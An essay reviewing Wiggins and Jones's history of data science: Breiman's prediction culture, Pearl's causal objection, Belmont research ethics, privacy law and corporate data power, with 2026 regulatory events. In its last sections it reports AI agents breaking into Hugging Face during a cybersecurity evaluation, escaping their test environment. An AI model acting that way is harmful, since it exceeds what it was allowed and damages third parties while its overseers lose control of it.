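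Jones makes this claim in a single sentence, and its only footnote cites Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who resisted the focus on prediction. The rest of the article shows that ensembles were successful and opaque (Breiman himself called them "almost inscrutable"), but not that anyone took up neural networks because ensembles had changed their standards.

Computing power is a simpler explanation. The revival is usually dated to 2012, when the neural network AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate in recognising images. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most machine-learning researchers had considered deep networks, those with many layers, impractical to run and theoretically inelegant. Graphics processors then made the computation practical.

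Researchers also needed a way to see that the networks were better. A benchmark is a shared data set used to rank methods by score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA paid for speech-recognition work that led to an influential early benchmark, and how an image-classification contest that ran from 2010 to 2017 became a showcase for deep learning. Language processing changed later. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a small community that judged systems by impressive demonstrations until benchmarks took over in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

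Breiman's essay contains further evidence against Jones's claim. In the mid-1980s, neural networks already had an enthusiastic following among researchers whose goal was accuracy. By 2001 support vector machines were beginning to replace them. On one set of handwritten postcode digits, a support vector machine had an error rate of 4.1 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for a neural network built specially for the task. A support vector machine with thousands of variables is not much easier to understand than a neural network. The researchers' values need not have changed, since neural networks seem to have lost favour among them because another method predicted better, and to have regained it when they predicted better again.

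The claim is more plausible for people outside machine learning. Breiman's friends in biostatistics told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression and would choose it over a more accurate black box. A hospital or bank that later adopted a random forest had given up that preference, and might well have found a neural network easier to accept. Historians could test this by checking whether early adopters of ensembles also took up neural networks sooner than similar organisations.

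Benchmarks also depend on part of what Jones describes, because a high score persuades only people who accept accuracy as the right measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks which rewarded accuracy above all suited deep learning, since larger networks reliably scored better, and so helped to drive out other methods around 2014. One of those methods was boosting, which itself builds ensembles. Jones is therefore probably right that the revival of neural networks needed a culture that prized prediction. But decades of benchmarks helped to spread that culture as well as ensembles, so "rests squarely" gives ensembles too much credit.

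The culture has continued to spread. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, the use of deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in the health, life, physical and social sciences, while the use of linear and logistic regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than output. Logistic regression is still used most in medicine, as Breiman's friends would have expected. These trends show which tools scientists use but not why, and some scientists may have turned to deep learning because they now work with images and text.

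### Pearl's objection and the attempts at a merger

Pearl's objection is that a model can predict perfectly well and still give bad advice. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients, with these invented results:

| | On the drug | Not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 die | 18 of 100 die |

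An insurer who knows only that a patient takes the drug should predict a 33 per cent chance of death, and will be right on average. In Pearl's notation this is *p(death | drug)*. A health minister needs *p(death | do(drug))*, the death rate if everyone had to take the drug. With 100 severe and 100 mild cases, that rate is 22.5 per cent, or 45 deaths. If nobody took the drug, 60 would die. The drug therefore saves lives, even though patients who take it are more likely to die than those who don't.

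Testing the insurer's model on more patients would not reveal the problem, because doctors would have chosen those patients' treatments in the same way. To get from 33 per cent to 22.5, an analyst has to know that severity affects who receives the drug. Pearl holds that no amount of data about associations can show the effect of an intervention without an experiment or an assumption of this kind.

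In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Pearl (2020) applied this point to both cultures. He first thought Breiman was contrasting description with causal explanation. On rereading the essay, he decided that both cultures describe data and differ in whether people can interpret the description. A logistic regression on the bottom row of the table would be easy to read, and would tempt readers to blame the drug. This weakens the idea that machine learning gave up explanation for prediction, since many of the models it displaced had never explained much, and replacing them often sacrificed only readability.

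Pearl also made a large concession to Breiman. He wrote that an opaque algorithm can safely make the predictions once a causal model has determined what to estimate and which variables to take into account. In the drug example, a person would decide to include severity in the table, and a random forest could then estimate the death rates within each row.

Some statisticians go further and deny that the two cultures are still separate. Hooker and Mentch (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, point out that even a very flexible algorithm can fit within a data model of the form *outcome = f(measurements) + error*, provided *f* need not be a simple formula. On this basis, statisticians have worked out how much a random forest's predictions would vary from sample to sample, so they can give a prediction a margin of uncertainty. Daoud and Dubhashi (2021), in *Melting together prediction and inference*,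 also argue for joining the two approaches. The journals and university departments that Breiman criticised now publish and teach machine learning.

The same statistical work exposed a fault in Breiman's way of getting information out of a forest. He scrambled the values of one variable among the patients and measured how much worse the predictions became. If two variables normally rise and fall together, scrambling one of them creates patients unlike any real ones, and Hooker and Mentch found that this tends to exaggerate the importance of both. Variables 12 and 17 in the hepatitis data rose and fell together in this way. Breiman's conclusion about them probably still holds, because he also tested each variable alone, but someone who relied only on scrambling could easily reach a wrong conclusion.

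Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Researchers are still working on the second part for neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards safety research likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In October 2026, Cammarata was more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

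## Ethics, corporate power and regulation

An accurate model may still depend on data that a company had no right to use, and testing its predictions won't reveal the problem. In the last part of *How Data Happened*, Wiggins and Jones ask who decides what organisations may do with data about people, and who can stop them. Their discussion of ethics goes back to a medical scandal that pushed the US government to define ethical research and give somebody the power to enforce that definition.

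### Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. For forty years its researchers withheld treatment. Wiggins told Hendrix that they also worked to keep the men from learning that a treatment existed, and from being drafted, because army doctors would have treated them. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972. The government shut it down, and Congress set up a commission on research ethics.

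The commission's Belmont Report of 1978 contains three principles for research on human subjects. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, which usually requires their informed consent. Beneficence means weighing a study's harms against its benefits and minimizing the harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Wiggins finds it useful to keep these principles separate. A project can do good without anyone's consent, and a company can prove that its system is fair even if the system harms everyone equally.

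Institutional review boards enforce the principles. A board is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that examines proposed studies and can reject them. Researchers who want federal money need its approval. Jones told Hendrix that many scientists find the process arduous and annoying.

Jones concludes from this history that ethical principles must have enough substance to guide a difficult decision, and that an institution must have the power to apply them. He thinks neither condition is "particularly clear" in companies, though he does not insist that review boards are the right model for them. Wiggins worries that powerful people can define "ethics" however they like. An ethics team also has little power over executives if they can dissolve it when it becomes inconvenient. In *People Power and AI*, a May 2023 Future Hindsight interview with both men, Wiggins said that the major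 technology companies had been disbanding their AI ethics teams.

The law explains much of the difference between universities and companies, since the duty to get ethics approval mostly comes with federal funding. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread online. Researchers from Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell's review board decided it had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment. Drug companies are an exception, and have to submit their trials to review boards because the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve their products. So this kind of oversight can work for profit-seeking companies if a regulator controls something they need.

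### Training a model on users' conversations

In *Data Ethics*, Spencer (2019) reported on a talk in which Wiggins adapted the Belmont principles for companies. He thought informed consent had become murky now that people get free services in exchange for constant spying. He would ask whether users have a real chance to decide how a company uses their data. He considered avoiding harm too low a standard, because a company could meet it by never dealing with anyone. His test of justice was whether you would be happy to be anyone involved, such as the passenger or the driver in a ride-hailing system.

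Jones told Future Hindsight that the history of the web was shaped partly by browsers making people opt out of being spied on. An AI company would be using a similar default if it trained its next chatbot on users' conversations unless they turned off a setting. Most users would leave the setting alone, which is weak evidence that they agreed. Some of the people affected would have no setting to change, such as a depressed friend whose illness a user disclosed when asking how to help.

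Training on users' conversations might improve a chatbot for millions of people, but it might also lead the model to repeat private information. Removing names gives less protection than it seems to. Spencer recounts how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, showed that supposedly anonymous medical records could be matched to named people through demographic details in other files. In 1997 she emailed the governor of Massachusetts his own health records. Netflix cancelled a second prediction contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit. Researchers had shown that they could identify subscribers from a few film ratings, which reveal far less about a person than a long conversation with a chatbot usually does.

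Whether the company's use of conversations is just depends on whose conversations it uses. If it exempts business customers, who can negotiate contracts, then people on the free service bear the risk for a product that benefits everyone, a position the company's executives might not accept for themselves.

The company can still train on conversations, but this suggests that it should ask first, leave out sensitive subjects and let people withdraw before training starts, since removing one person's words from a finished model is difficult. Jones's second condition then becomes the harder one to meet. Someone must be able to delay the model if the product team ignores these requirements.

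The company may answer that society will lose out if it holds AI back. In the version of this argument that Jones gave Hendrix, somebody says that we shouldn't be Luddites and must consider AI's long-term consequences for all of society. This argument is about the benefit to people as a whole, whereas respect for persons requires regard for each individual. Jones thinks a serious ethical analysis has to consider both the collective benefit and respect for persons.

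The conflict between consent and benefit is often smaller than the company's answer suggests. If ten million people use the chatbot and a third agree to share their conversations, the company still has data from more than three million people. A model trained on that data may be only slightly worse than one trained on data from all ten million. Sometimes the loss will be large, for instance if the people who refuse have unusual medical problems that the training data needs to include. The Tuskegee study is little help in judging such cases because it lacked consent and, according to Wiggins, was also scientifically useless.

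### The Privacy Act and the advertising platforms

In 1974, Congress created the Belmont commission and came close to regulating corporate data. Senator Sam Ervin, who had chaired the Senate's Watergate investigation, introduced a bill to give every American citizen the right to control their personal data. According to Tarnoff, the bill covered government and corporate databases. Members of Congress discussed justice as well as privacy, including the harm that automatic decisions might do to less powerful groups.

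The bill that became the Privacy Act had support in both parties, but businesses strongly opposed it. One credit card company warned that restricting the flow of information would raise costs for industry and consumers, another argument that put the general benefit above individual control. Congress gave way and limited the act to the federal government. Later laws imposed some limits on companies, notably the 1996 act that restricts how healthcare companies use patients' information, but Congress left most of the private sector alone.

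Wiggins and Jones regard this as a major missed opportunity. In their view, the free use of personal data came to seem "a natural state of affairs", and companies built businesses that depended on it. Jones told Future Hindsight that in the early days of the internet nobody knew how people would pay for content or email. Venture investors helped settle the question because they expect most of their companies to fail and look for the few that could grow enough to cover the losses. A free service grows faster than one that charges, and can sell advertising once it has an audience.

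Such a company uses personal data to choose whatever will hold each person's attention, Wiggins explained in the same interview, and to convince marketers that its advertising space is valuable because it knows so much about the people who will see it. Marketers only have to believe this claim, so companies have a reason to collect detailed data even where the details do little to improve the advertising. The data scientist Jeff Hammerbacher lamented that the best minds of his generation were working out how to make people click on ads. Jones told Hendrix that corporate and government interests had pushed an extraordinary technology into "incredibly narrow furrows".

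Europe provides a rough comparison for judging how much of this Ervin's bill would have prevented. In 1973 Sweden passed a data protection law that covered companies, and France did so in 1978, yet American advertising platforms later dominated both countries. Regulators may have enforced these laws too weakly, and the platforms had grown large at home before they arrived. Still, the comparison suggests that a broader Privacy Act would have needed strong enforcement to make much difference.

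Wiggins cites his employer, the *New York Times*, as evidence that companies had an alternative to advertising. Readers proved willing to pay, though many smart people thought its paywall ridiculous in 2011. The lesson may not extend to social networks because their value, unlike a newspaper's, depends on users' friends also joining, and a fee would drive some of those friends away.

### An unstable three-player game

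Wiggins describes the struggle over data as an "unstable three-player game" between state power, corporate power and people power. He used almost the same phrase in the 2019 talk that Spencer reported, and the idea organises the last chapter of the book. States pass laws and create the conditions in which companies compete. Companies can restrain one another, for example by removing a rival's product from their platforms. People supply companies with labour, money and data, and they vote. Wiggins told Hendrix that "we rob ourselves of solutions" if we wait for only one of the three to act.

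The remedies that he and Jones recommend draw on all three powers. Jones told Future Hindsight that people think first of national legislation, while much of the most important work happens in cities and states, especially on facial recognition. He also encouraged parents to question the software that schools introduce. But governments have mixed motives, because an agency that can obtain companies' records has a reason to let companies keep them. In the same interview, Jones mentioned the NSA's efforts to renew a surveillance law that lets it capture large amounts of data about Americans.

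Antitrust enforcement would give users more alternatives, though several advertising companies might compete to collect more data. Tech workers have influence while their skills are scarce, and would lose some of it if AI could do their jobs. Rivalry between companies can protect privacy surprisingly well. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta told investors that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so protecting privacy cost it much less than it cost Meta. Apple may protect privacy less reliably when its own revenue is at stake.

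Because each of these remedies has a weakness, Jones puts some of his hope in coalitions. Civil rights leaders, for example, have sometimes joined with corporations to check government power. The partners in a coalition may dislike working together, but Jones thinks political action would be impossible if they had to share all their values.

Wiggins finds hope in the instability of the game, because no company's dominance has to last. Reforms may not last either. Tarnoff describes the authors' goal as an equilibrium that makes data "compatible with democracy", but Wiggins told Hendrix that the contest might never settle. If it doesn't, supporters of a good privacy law will have to keep defending its budget and enforcement after it passes.

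### Would rebalancing be enough?

Tarnoff wants to change the structures behind people's choices, and he thinks these remedies would preserve "the basic contours of our social order". Events in the 1970s partly support his view, because the incentive to collect data remained after Congress acted. Wiggins points out that Congress restrained the government's use of data, but power over data then moved to companies, which faced no equivalent check.

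The Belmont reforms are good evidence for gradualism. They made a study like Tuskegee much harder to run, and they did not have to end racism or change the economy first. They worked because they identified a specific abuse and gave review boards the power to prevent it. A law against default tracking could work similarly. A law against corporate influence over lawmaking would be harder to pass, because the companies it targeted would use that influence to stop it. Gradualism is therefore more convincing as a remedy for particular harms than for the concentration of wealth behind them.

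Tarnoff's examples of a different politics include community broadband networks and gig workers who coordinate despite the apps that separate them. These are no larger than the changes that Wiggins and Jones propose, and he acknowledges that his politics may borrow their strategies and be just as slow. The main difference is ownership. A town that runs its own network doesn't have to persuade a company to respect its residents' privacy, though it still has to find the money and expertise.

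### Applying the framework in 2026

In March 2023 Wiggins told Hendrix that he wanted the book to remain useful in another three years. One test came in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees were using people power to ask the state to act. They had good reason to, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. Competition between companies helped users when Apple restricted tracking, but here it is part of the problem. The call for an international effort also shows a gap in the framework, which treats state power as a single player even though governments compete with each other too.

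In November, California sued OpenAI, accusing the company of building AI without safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The case concerns a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The suit fits Jones's advice to look below the national level. A court can compel a company to act, which an internal ethics team can't do.

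The White House took a softer approach. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This is a modest advance by Jones's two conditions. The companies may have to hire auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due a month after that deadline. The commitments are also voluntary, and unless the auditors can stop a release, they will have less power than a university review board.

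Wiggins's framework still helps in asking who can force whom to do what. It is less useful for forecasting, because almost any result is possible in an unstable game, and it doesn't settle whether slowing AI development is a good idea.

### Jones and catastrophic risk

Future Hindsight interviewed Wiggins and Jones shortly after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Wiggins thought AI was unlikely to dominate humans in our lifetime, because humans create, deploy and maintain it. Jones warned against confusing "the end of humanity" with the harm that automated decisions are doing now or will do soon, and thought the public was often talking about the wrong things. He said critics of these immediate harms had worked for nearly a decade without enough recognition, but he thought the debate would be richer with both kinds of criticism.

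Jones was therefore concerned about priorities and did not dismiss catastrophic risk. The line about science fiction in the American Historical Association's handout for the 2023 congressional briefing, which could suggest that he did, probably came from another speaker, the historian Jeffrey Yost. It appears under a heading that matches the title of Yost's paper, as given in the University of Minnesota's *Yost Makes Multiple Trips to Capitol Hill to Offer Historical Perspective* (2023). Jones gave opening remarks, commented and asked questions, but the handout includes none of his remarks. The line is also unlikely to have represented the whole panel's view, since another panellist, Matthew Connelly, was director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

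Jones's more recent public comments concern other dangers. In 2025 GW Today quoted him on AI's potential to disrupt "everything from essay grading to signals intelligence", and his 2026 interview with Bordonaro covered work, knowledge and surveillance law.

Wiggins's reason for doubting that AI will dominate people looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face. Humans had created and deployed the AI agents that carried it out, yet the agents still broke into another organisation's systems. The attack shows that building and running a system does not guarantee control over it, though it was far from an existential catastrophe. It also makes Jones's distinction harder to apply, because it was a present harm of the kind that people worried about catastrophic risk had predicted.

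Jones is right that attention is limited, and a legislature that spends a year on extinction risk may neglect people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied benefits. But the Belmont principles don't always favour the immediate problem. A small chance of a disaster that kills millions is a serious harm, and the people exposed to it have not consented. Some remedies would address both problems. For example, an auditor with the power to delay a release could check whether a model reveals private conversations and whether its agents stay inside their test environment.
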